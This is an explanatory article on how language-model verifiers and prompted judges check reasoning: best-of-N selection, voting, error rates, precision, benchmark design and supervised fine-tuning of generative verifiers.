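# Trained verifiers and prompted judges: how well language models check reasoning, and what better checking saves

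## What it means to check a solution with a language model

Language models solve mathematics problems, answer science questions and write programs, and their wrong solutions often read as well as their right ones. A verifier is a language model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is correct. Its final judgment is called the verdict, and is usually a Yes or a No, or the probability it gives to Yes. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to supply rewards when training other models.

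A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts the average in English at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same problem gets the same solution every time. At higher settings, each run can produce a different solution. Developers also use token counts to measure computation, because each additional token the model writes takes another pass through the model.

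Language models usually do better on reasoning problems if they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot that has three cars in it when two more arrive. Instead of replying "5", the model writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, before giving the answer. Verifiers mostly judge solutions of this kind, which end with a final answer.

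### Choosing among many attempts

Because sampling is random, a model that fails on its first try may succeed on a later one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. With 100 solutions per problem, at least one reached the right answer on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000, at least one did on 98.44%. But the right solution still has to be picked out from the rest. They tried voting and an existing model that scores answers, and the best of these selection methods improved only from 40.50% of problems correct with 100 solutions to 41.41% with 10,000.

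Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of thought by hand, all from correct solutions to easier, grade-school problems, and found that over 90% were sound. So the rare right answers usually came from good reasoning that a checker could recognize, rather than from lucky guesses, but the methods for recognizing it were poor.

Correct solutions are easier to pick out in programming and formal proof, since unit tests can run a program and a proof checker can confirm a proof. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, making 250 attempts per fault and using tests to select among them raised the share that a DeepSeek model fixed from 15.9% to 56%. But tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems in one set of programming contests had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Word problems in ordinary language have no such tool. Models newer than those of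 2024 still produce correct solutions that checkers fail to pick out. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work. Perfect selection would have solved 98.9% of the tasks, but the best score they reached with a real selection method was 86.5%.

The simplest way to choose a solution is to vote. Self-consistency samples $N$ solutions with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and, without a verifier, returns the most common answer, which is the $a$ that maximizes $\sum_i \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$. The idea is that incorrect solutions tend to reach different answers, while correct ones all reach the same answer. This works surprisingly well for such a crude method. With 40 samples per problem, Wang and colleagues raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school problems from 56.5% to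 74.4%. Voting requires final answers that can be compared, so it suits numerical answers better than essays or proofs.

Best-of-N uses a verifier instead. It samples $N$ solutions, has the verifier score each one, and returns the solution with the highest score, regardless of how many others agree with it.

A correct solution and an incomplete one can give very different answers, as in a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest. The task is to count the triples of nonnegative integers $(a, b, c)$ that add up to 300 and satisfy $ab(a+b) + bc(b+c) + ca(c+a) = 6{,}000{,}000$. The two conditions reduce to $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c) = 0$, so at least one of the three numbers must be 100. Fixing one of them at 100 leaves 201 ways to split the remaining 200 between the other two, which makes 603 over the three positions. This counts the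 triple (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 601. A solver who finds only that triple and stops will answer 1.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, drew 200 solutions to this problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of 2024. They then prompted the same model to check each solution 50 times and averaged the verdicts. These were the six highest-scoring answers:

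| Final answer | Solutions giving it | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |

Self-consistency returns 1, which wins the vote by a wide margin, while best-of-N returns 601, which only one solution reached. Sampling more solutions would not correct the vote, because a larger vote is only more likely to return the model's most probable answer. On this exam, voting over 10,000 solutions did no better than voting over 50.

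This example makes checking look better than it does overall. On the whole exam, best-of-N solved 8 of 15 problems and voting solved 4, in a single run. On 500 problems from MATH, where the most common answer is usually right, best-of-N solved 467 and voting solved 460. Zhao and colleagues estimate that checking 200 solutions 50 times each, at about 13,000 tokens a check, takes about 130 million tokens and costs roughly $650 per question at the prices of the time. They reduced this to $200 by discarding weak candidates early, and to $12 by using a cheaper model for the checking.

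### Kinds of verifier

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong solution judged correct, and its rate is the share of all wrong solutions that are accepted. A false rejection is a correct solution judged wrong, and its rate is the share of all correct solutions that are rejected. Both errors matter in best-of-N. In the AIME example, if the judge had rejected the one solution that reached 601, there would have been no other correct solution to select. If it had scored the eleven solutions that reached 6 slightly higher, one of those would have been selected instead.

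A discriminative verifier reads the solution once and outputs a number between 0 and 1, without writing a check. A generative verifier first writes a step-by-step check, called the rationale, and then gives its verdict. For a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and a rationale $v$, its score is $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v)$, the probability of the token "Yes" given all three. Since each rationale comes out a little different, one can sample several and average the scores. This can improve accuracy by using more computation, an option that a discriminative verifier does not offer.

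*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where writing a rationale helps. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but come with 20% off as a bundle. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. The bundle actually costs $16, and Tim saves $34. The paper's discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. Its generative verifier recomputed the price of the bundle, found the mismatch and gave the solution 0.0015, averaged over many rationales. This is one hand-picked problem, but it shows how writing a rationale lets the verifier redo the calculation instead of relying on how the solution looks.

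Verifiers also differ in what they judge. An outcome verifier gives one verdict on the whole solution, while a process verifier judges each step and so can also locate the error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a well-known process verifier on 800,000 human labels of single steps. They scored each solution by the probability that every step is right, calculated as the product of the step scores, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60. When this verifier chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of a MATH test set, clearly better than choosing with an outcome verifier or by voting.

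When the right answers are known, a program can label outcomes automatically, but a person has to read the steps to label them. Outcome labels are cruder, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still count as correct. How much this matters depends on the subject. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that the two kinds of label led to similar final performance on grade-school problems, and that verifiers trained only on outcomes learned to approximate judgments of the steps. The paper's explanation is that in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Process verifiers can be discriminative or generative, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains.

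### Prompted or trained

The most important distinction for what follows is how the verifier gained its ability to check. A prompted judge is an instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow requests, that is asked to check a solution without further training. The request can be short. A prompt printed in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) casts the model as a critic of solutions to logic puzzles, tells it to look for missed cases and unsupported conclusions, and has it finish with one of two fixed phrases so that a program can read the verdict.

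A trained verifier is a model that a developer has trained to check solutions by updating its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. One of the two main ways to do this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples of the desired output and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each next token of those examples a higher probability. Training minimizes $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the input and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired output. For a generative verifier, the input is a problem with a solution, and the desired output is a good rationale that ends in the right verdict.

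Reinforcement learning doesn't require example text for the verifier to copy. The verifier writes its own check, and a program compares the verdict with the known truth and gives a reward, for example 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward for the end result doesn't show which step of the reasoning deserved it. Verifier training began with supervised fine-tuning and has lately moved toward reinforcement learning, according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026).

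The vocabulary of this literature has a trap in it. Many papers call a generative verifier a GenRM, for "generative reward model", and Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use "GenRM-Base" for a prompted judge and "GenRM-FT" for the fine-tuned version. "Base" here means only that nobody has trained the model for checking. Their GenRM-Base is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a thoroughly instruction-tuned model. Elsewhere a base model is nearly the opposite, a raw model that has learned to predict the next token of ordinary text and nothing more. Lightman and colleagues use the word that way, and so do Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who found that raw Llama 3 models solved problems poorly because the question-and-answer format was unfamiliar to them. A reader who takes GenRM-Base for a raw model will credit training with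 far too much. ("False positive" needs similar care: for most authors it is a wrong solution accepted, but Zhao and colleagues use it for a correct solution rejected.)

### How the question arose

Trained verifiers came first. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI worked with GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (weights) and still failed at much grade-school arithmetic. They commissioned 8,500 word problems, now known as GSM8K, and fine-tuned one model on them to write solutions. That model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and a second model learned from these marks to predict the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the one that the second model ranked highest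 became the answer.

With this arrangement, a model of 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion that answered once, about the same gain as from a thirtyfold increase in model size. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems. Results also got worse beyond 400 candidates per problem, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier ranked a large model's solutions well, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on rough cues and did little real checking.

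In 2021 there was hardly an alternative to training a model to check solutions. Once chat models arrived, one could simply prompt a model to do it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4, prompted to compare chatbot answers, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It was less reliable on mathematics. In 20 trials on ten questions, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct 14 times. This fell to 6 when it was asked to reason first, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but was misled by the wrong answer it was shown. Twenty trials with a 2023 model prove little about today's judges, but they do show that a model can solve a problem and still fail to check someone else's solution to it.

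The central question is what training a model to check solutions adds over simply prompting the same model, and whether the gain justifies the extra work. Training requires labelled solutions and usually rationales from a stronger model, and it takes further work whenever a better model comes out. Singhi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned verifier matched its prompted counterpart with much less computing. Kwok and colleagues object that trained scoring models are tied to their training data and often fail in new domains, and they obtained their 86.5% with no extra training. Voting is an alternative to both methods, since the tokens used to write a rationale could instead go toward generating another solution.

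## How the quality of verification is measured

Researchers measure a verifier by running it on solutions they already know to be correct or wrong and counting its mistakes. Papers condense these counts into different scores, and a judge can look good on one score but close to useless on another.

### Scores built from the two error rates

Let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $t$ the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The false acceptance rate is then $f$, and the false rejection rate is $1-t$. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is $\pi t + (1-\pi)(1-f)$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the verifier's success on correct solutions and its success on wrong ones, $\tfrac{1}{2}(t + 1 - f)$. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that really are correct:

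$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time and two judges check its solutions. Both accept 80% of the correct solutions, but judge A accepts 40% of the wrong ones and judge B only 10%. The last column adds a judge that rejects every solution without reading it.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 87% | 70% |
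| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| Harmonic-mean F1 | 69% | 85% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 77% | none accepted |

Rejecting every solution gives higher accuracy than judge A, because most of the solutions are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as a coin toss. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is closest to what a user cares about. Fewer than half of the solutions that judge A accepts are correct, compared with about three-quarters for judge B. The two judges recognize correct solutions equally well, so this difference comes entirely from how often they accept wrong ones.

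The F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, $2t(1-f)/(t+1-f)$, so it is low when either rate is low. A judge that accepts 98% of correct solutions but rejects only 20% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 59% and an F1 of 33%. Two benchmarks of mathematical checking, *ProcessBench* (2024) and *Hard2Verify* (2025), use this score. Elsewhere in statistics, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of $t$ and precision. If 90% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything gets 95% on the usual F1 and zero on the ProcessBench version. *Hard2Verify* calls its score "balanced F1" to avoid confusion between the two.

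Precision has the drawback that it depends on the solver as well as the judge. Suppose the problems get harder and the solver is right only 1% of the time. Even if their error rates stay the same, the precision of judge A falls to 2% and that of judge B to 7%. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider this situation for research problems, where a human expert has to read whatever the verifier lets through. They count how many accepted candidates the expert reads for each valid one, which is the inverse of precision:

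$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi) f}{\pi t}$$

With judge A, the expert reads about 50 candidates per valid solution, and with judge B about 13. A judge that rejected every candidate would be 99% accurate here but find no valid solutions. Nie and colleagues therefore fix a limit on false rejections, such as 5%, and measure how many wrong solutions a verifier can reject within that limit. This method suits a search for rare discoveries better than it suits homework problems, where a lost correct solution is easy to replace.

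The names of the errors cause more confusion than the formulas. Most papers treat correct solutions as the "positive" class, but *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) treats flawed ones as positive, so its "false negative" is a flawed proof that the judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues also swap the names. Balanced accuracy and the harmonic-mean F1 are the same under either convention, but precision and the usual F1 are not.

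Even papers that agree on the positive class can divide by different totals. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used a programming benchmark's unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth, and found that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found on the same benchmark that the false positive rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both are right, because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass,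 about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

### Asking the same judge again

Because a generative verifier samples its rationale, it may accept a solution on one run and reject it on the next. Naik and colleagues measure this by asking for three verdicts on each proof and reporting how often all three match. They call this measure "self-consistency", but it is unrelated to the voting method of that name. Agreement makes results reproducible, but it is not evidence that the verdicts are correct, since a judge that rejects every proof also agrees with itself every time.

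The obvious remedy for an unsteady judge is to collect several verdicts and vote. Suppose that judge A gives seven verdicts on each solution, and a solution passes if at least five are favorable. If every verdict on a wrong solution has an independent 40% chance of being favorable, the false acceptance rate becomes

$$\sum_{j=5}^{7} \binom{7}{j}\, 0.4^{j}\, 0.6^{7-j} \approx 0.096$$

or about 10%. The same vote passes 85% of the correct solutions, so 79% of what it accepts is right. Seven verdicts from A therefore do roughly the work of one from B, at seven times the price. The choice of five matters: a simple majority of four would still let through 29% of the wrong solutions.

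This calculation assumed that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. Suppose instead that half of the wrong solutions are persuasive and A accepts them 75% of the time, while it accepts the other half only 5% of the time. The average is still 40%, so A's scores in the table don't change. But the vote now accepts 76% of the persuasive wrong solutions and almost none of the others, so the false acceptance rate is 38% and precision rises only from 46% to 49%. More verdicts wouldn't help, because repetition removes random error but not systematic error. With the same five-sevenths bar and an unlimited number of verdicts, A would accept every correct solution and every persuasive wrong one, and precision would be back at 46%.

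Three verdicts from A would all match on 35% of solutions if its errors were purely random, and on 61% in the case with persuasive solutions. More agreement between repeated verdicts is therefore a sign here that voting will help less.

Real judges show both patterns. Iyengar shows that, with many solutions to choose from, a majority vote of $k$ verdicts has lower precision than a single verdict exactly when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. He tested this on published verdicts from eight language models, treating each verdict as a call to one of the eight at random. On 500 problems from MATH, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which made the extra calls useless. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models,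 so these errors were not specific to any single judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the final success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, met the same problem when they tried to automate their own grading. They had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy on these proofs was 85%, but its precision was zero because every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor adding a reference solution to the prompt fixed the problem.

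If a prompted judge's errors are mostly random, asking it several times is a simple alternative to training, and the gain from training is that it saves computation. Repeated verdicts won't correct systematic errors, though, so those require a better judge.

### From single verdicts to a choice among solutions

Best-of-N requires a verifier to rank solutions to the same problem, and accuracy on single solutions can fail to measure this ability. For example, a solver might get an easy problem right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. A judge that accepts every solution to the easy problem and rejects every solution to the hard one has an accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 90%. But it gives all solutions to the same problem the same verdict, so best-of-N with this judge picks at random. Conversely, a judge that is too strict may reject every solution but still score the correct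 ones higher, in which case best-of-N would always choose a correct solution when there is one.

A milder form of this occurs in real data. Iyengar found that a verifier that scores proposed fixes to software faults gave higher scores to fixes for easier faults. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct solution scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The verifier's AUROC was 0.79 over all fixes pooled, but 0.75 among fixes for the same fault. Only comparisons within a problem matter for best-of-N, so the pooled figure overstates how well the verifier ranks solutions for that purpose.

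The direct measure is best-of-N success, the share of problems on which the highest-scoring solution is correct. Drawing one batch of solutions per problem and checking the winner gives a noisy estimate. Singhi and colleagues instead draw a larger pool of $N$ solutions and calculate the average result over every possible batch of $k$. They sort the pool from the highest score to the lowest. With positions counted from one, let $c_r$ be 1 if the solution in position $r$ is correct and 0 if not. The success rate for batches of $k$ is then

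$$\sum_{r=1}^{N-k+1} c_r \binom{N-r}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The solution in position $r$ wins a batch only if the other $k-1$ members all come from the $N-r$ solutions below it, and the binomial coefficient counts such batches. Dividing by the total number of batches gives the chance that the winner is correct. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws of the pool, and it uses every solution the researchers generated.

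Suppose the formula is applied to four solutions that, from highest score to lowest, are wrong, correct, correct and wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the top solution has the higher score in three, the second in two and the third in one. Best-of-2 accuracy is therefore $(0 + 2 + 1)/6 = 50\%$, no better than choosing at random. Best-of-3 accuracy is 25% and best-of-4 accuracy is zero, the same kind of decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw with very large pools.

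### How an imperfect verifier limits repeated sampling

Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time on a particular problem. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 97%. If the verifier answers only Yes or No and the system returns a random accepted solution, the chance of success after $N$ attempts, by a formula that Iyengar proves, is

$$\frac{\pi t}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \pi t + (1-\pi) f$$

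The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, and the fraction in front of it is precision. With ten attempts, judge A reaches 46% and judge B 76%. With a thousand, A stays at 46% and B reaches only 77%. More sampling makes it more likely that some solution passes, but doesn't change the probability that a passing solution is right.

The formula also shows that false rejections matter less as the number of attempts grows, because the solver can try again. With a single attempt, a correct solution that the verifier rejects is lost. In Iyengar's data on software agents, filtering single attempts through a verifier therefore lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

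Putting a model's average solving rate into this formula gives a poor forecast for a whole benchmark, because problems differ in difficulty. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

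Most verifiers give a score instead of a bare Yes or No, and the limit then depends on the very top of the score range. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work this out with the ROC curve, which plots $t$ against $f$ as the threshold for accepting a solution moves from strict to lenient. The area under this curve is the AUROC. For a given problem, they prove, the solver's accuracy and the verifier's ROC curve fully determine best-of-N success. With two samples it is

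$$\pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\cdot\text{AUROC}$$

because the verifier matters only if exactly one of the two is correct. For a judge that says only Yes or No, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so best-of-2 would raise the 30% solver to 38% with judge A and to 45% with judge B.

As $N$ grows, the overall area stops mattering. Best-of-N success tends toward

$$\frac{\lambda\pi}{\lambda\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. Roughly, it tells how many times likelier a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a top score. For judges A and B it is 2 and 8, which gives back their precision of 46% and 77%. If some correct solutions score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

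Results with few samples don't predict results with many, so comparing verifiers at best-of-4 doesn't show which is better at best-of-256. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform almost identically up to any chosen number of samples and then diverge, one toward perfect selection and the other toward none. In an experiment where a small Qwen model solved grade-school problems, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters picked equally well from a few samples, but their performance clearly differed with more.

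They also compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws solutions one at a time and stops at the first that scores above a threshold. For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is. With many samples, both methods converge to the same limit, which is set by the verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude from the ceiling that no amount of resampling lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct. When the penalty for returning a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models in that experiment, even ignoring the computation used. Programs for easy problems pass within a few attempts, so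 later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more often wrong. The verifiers in this study were unit tests, which give the same result each time they run on a program. If a language model's judgments of a program vary partly at random, voting across them can recover part of the loss, but it cannot remove systematic errors.

### What the benchmarks contain

*ProcessBench* tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or confirm that there is none. It has 3,400 cases, with 400 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two at olympiad level, according to *NCV* (2025), a paper on locating errors. Several human experts marked the errors. A verifier gets credit on a flawed solution only if it names the right step (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *The Hidden Signal of Verifier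 Strictness*). This is harder than giving a Yes or No verdict, because a judge that correctly rejects a solution but blames the wrong step fails. An F1 score on this benchmark therefore isn't comparable to one computed from plain verdicts.

*Hard2Verify* takes its problems from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It scores verifiers on judging every step, judging the whole response, and finding the first error. To test the last of these, one can ask the verifier for the first error directly, or ask it to label each step and take the first one labelled wrong. Labelling each step tended to improve balanced accuracy but had a mixed effect on F1, so a verifier's score depends partly on how the question is asked.

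Proofs have no final answer that a program could check, so proof benchmarks rely on human graders, which keeps them small. Mahdavi and colleagues use these three sets for judging single proofs:

| Set | Proofs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| ProofArena | 204, from three 2025 competitions | correct or incorrect, mostly from two or more graders |
| ProofBench | 429, from recent competitions | points out of 7, from expert graders |
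| Open Proof Corpus | about 3,000 for training, 292 for testing | correct or incorrect |

Naik and colleagues also use the first two, along with IMO-GradingBench, another set of olympiad proofs graded out of 7. But on ProofBench they count only a 7 as correct, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues also accept a 6. A judge that accepts proofs with small gaps will score higher under the looser rule, so the two papers' ProofBench scores are not directly comparable.

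Benchmarks for choosing the best of several proofs are even smaller. One has 29 problems with 16 proofs each, and only 14 of the problems have at least one correct proof, so a perfect selector would score 48%. A single problem changes the score by more than three points, so a difference of that size between two selection methods is very weak evidence that one is better.

### Shortcuts, wrong labels and lucky answers

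A method can score well on such a set without checking the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues show this on the Open Proof Corpus with two deliberately shallow methods. For the first, they trained a small classifier on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model produced from each problem and proof. It scored 75.34%, about five points above Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a fixed rule that predicts "correct" only if the problem does not contain the word "triangle" and the text contains a row of three hyphens. It scored 65.07%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%.

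The rule works because of how the corpus was made. Language models often fail at geometry, so "triangle" predicts a bad proof. Hyphens between sections predict a good one, because OpenAI's reasoning models often use them and wrote more correct proofs than the others. With 292 test proofs, chance can move a score by two or three points either way, which is enough to explain the rule's narrow lead over Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.4%. The classifier's score is much too high to be explained by chance. A verifier trained on data like this could learn to recognize topics and authors, and doing so would raise its score on a test drawn from the same data. ProofArena has a similar weakness, since most of its correct proofs come from Google's Gemini.

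The labels have errors too. The human graders on the Open Proof Corpus have an estimated accuracy of 90.4%, so even a flawless judge would appear to be wrong on about one proof in ten. The majority of eight verdicts from the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the labels 87.67% of the time. That corresponds to a true accuracy of nearly 97% if the graders' mistakes are random, but less if the model tends to overlook the same errors as the graders. The test results don't distinguish these cases, so the test is poorly suited to comparing strong judges.

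As a remedy, Mahdavi and colleagues add a second test, built from problems with a definite final answer. They chose 19 hard competition problems that GPT-OSS-120B solves at least once but less than 70% of the time. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, written by two models, so guessing from the topic or the author does no better than chance. The labels reliably show whether the final answer is right, because a program compares the answers. The main measure is precision, the share of accepted solutions whose final answer is right. A judge they trained by reinforcement learning improved clearly on proofs but not on this measure, so the test measures something that the proof scores don't.

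Final answers bring back the weakness of outcome labels, which also count lucky solutions as correct. How often wrong reasoning ends in the right answer depends on how hard the problem is. *ProcessBench* reports the share of solutions with a right final answer in which the human experts nonetheless found a wrong step:

| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
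| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The grade-school figure agrees with Brown and colleagues' grading by hand. For the hardest problems in the table, the final answer is almost no guide to whether the reasoning is sound. The solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, so the shares may have changed since, but *ProcessBench* found that they rose with difficulty for every model it examined.

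A perfect checker of reasoning would therefore look bad under final-answer labels. On the Omni-MATH problems, it would reject more than half of the solutions marked correct, and each rejection would count as false. Its precision would not suffer, because every solution with a wrong final answer contains a mistake, so the checker would never accept one. This is a good reason to look at precision in the balanced test and to treat the test's false rejections with caution. But a judge's precision does not fall when it accepts a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer.

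## Fine-tuning a verifier on written checks

Labels that mark final answers right or wrong are easy to get, but they don't show a verifier how to find a mistake. Written checks do, but it is hard to get enough good ones. Paying people to write them is expensive, and it gets harder as models work on problems that few people can solve. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had a language model write the checks, with help that the finished verifier would not get. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) lists *Generative Verifiers* as the early work on supervised training of generative verifiers.

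### Building the training set

The main experiment used grade-school math problems from GSM8K, about 7,200 for training and 1,300 for testing. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, wrote 50 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. Zhang and colleagues then drew at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem, for a total of up to about 230,000.

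Each solution now needed a rationale. The simplest way to get one is to ask a model for a step-by-step check that ends in Yes or No, and keep the check if its verdict matches the known answer. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the surviving rationales are still poor, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose that a model checks a share $q$ of the solutions properly, always judging those correctly, and flips a coin on the rest. All the proper checks survive the filter, but so do half of the guesses, which then make up this share of the training data:

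$$\frac{(1-q)/2}{q + (1-q)/2} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

If the model guesses on half of the solutions, a third of the surviving rationales are guesses. Each of these reads like a full check, but it either approves every step of a correct solution without testing it or objects to something harmless in a wrong one. A verifier trained on such text learns to write checks that have little to do with the solution.

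Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the model a reference solution while it wrote each check. The reference could be any solution that reached the right answer, including one by the same model. The prompt tells the model to act as a mathematics teacher and use this "Expected Answer" to find any wrong step. The cable problem described earlier shows how this helps, although it comes from the test set. A model that sees the flawed solution, which ends in a saving of $42, beside one that ends in $34 only has to find where they diverge, which is at the price of the bundle. The filter on the verdict still applies afterwards.

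The labels can be wrong, because the program sometimes marks a right answer wrong and bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues kept the rationales for a solution only if more than half of those written for it agreed with the program. They also balanced the training data so that half of the solutions were correct. Otherwise, a verifier could lower its training loss just by favoring the more common verdict.

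Finally, they removed the reference solution from the training examples, because the verifier won't have one in use and must learn to write the check without it. The input of each example is the problem, the solution to be checked and the sentence "Let's verify step by step." The target output is the rationale, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the correct "Yes" or "No".

### The loss and the score

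Training mixes checking with solving. Let $D_{\text{check}}$ be the examples just described, and let $D_{\text{solve}}$ be a set of problems with correct solutions as the desired output. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, D_{\text{check}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, D_{\text{solve}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much solving counts. Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1/4$ for GSM8K. They expected practice at producing correct solutions to help the model recognize them. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 64 examples each, and they kept the version that judged a separate set of solutions best.

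The verdict is a single token at the end of a long rationale, and the loss weights every token equally. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the rationale and very little directly from the verdict, so the quality of the rationales matters. Some later recipes change the balance between the two.

To score a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, the trained verifier samples $K$ rationales $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and averages the probability of "Yes" after each:

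$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

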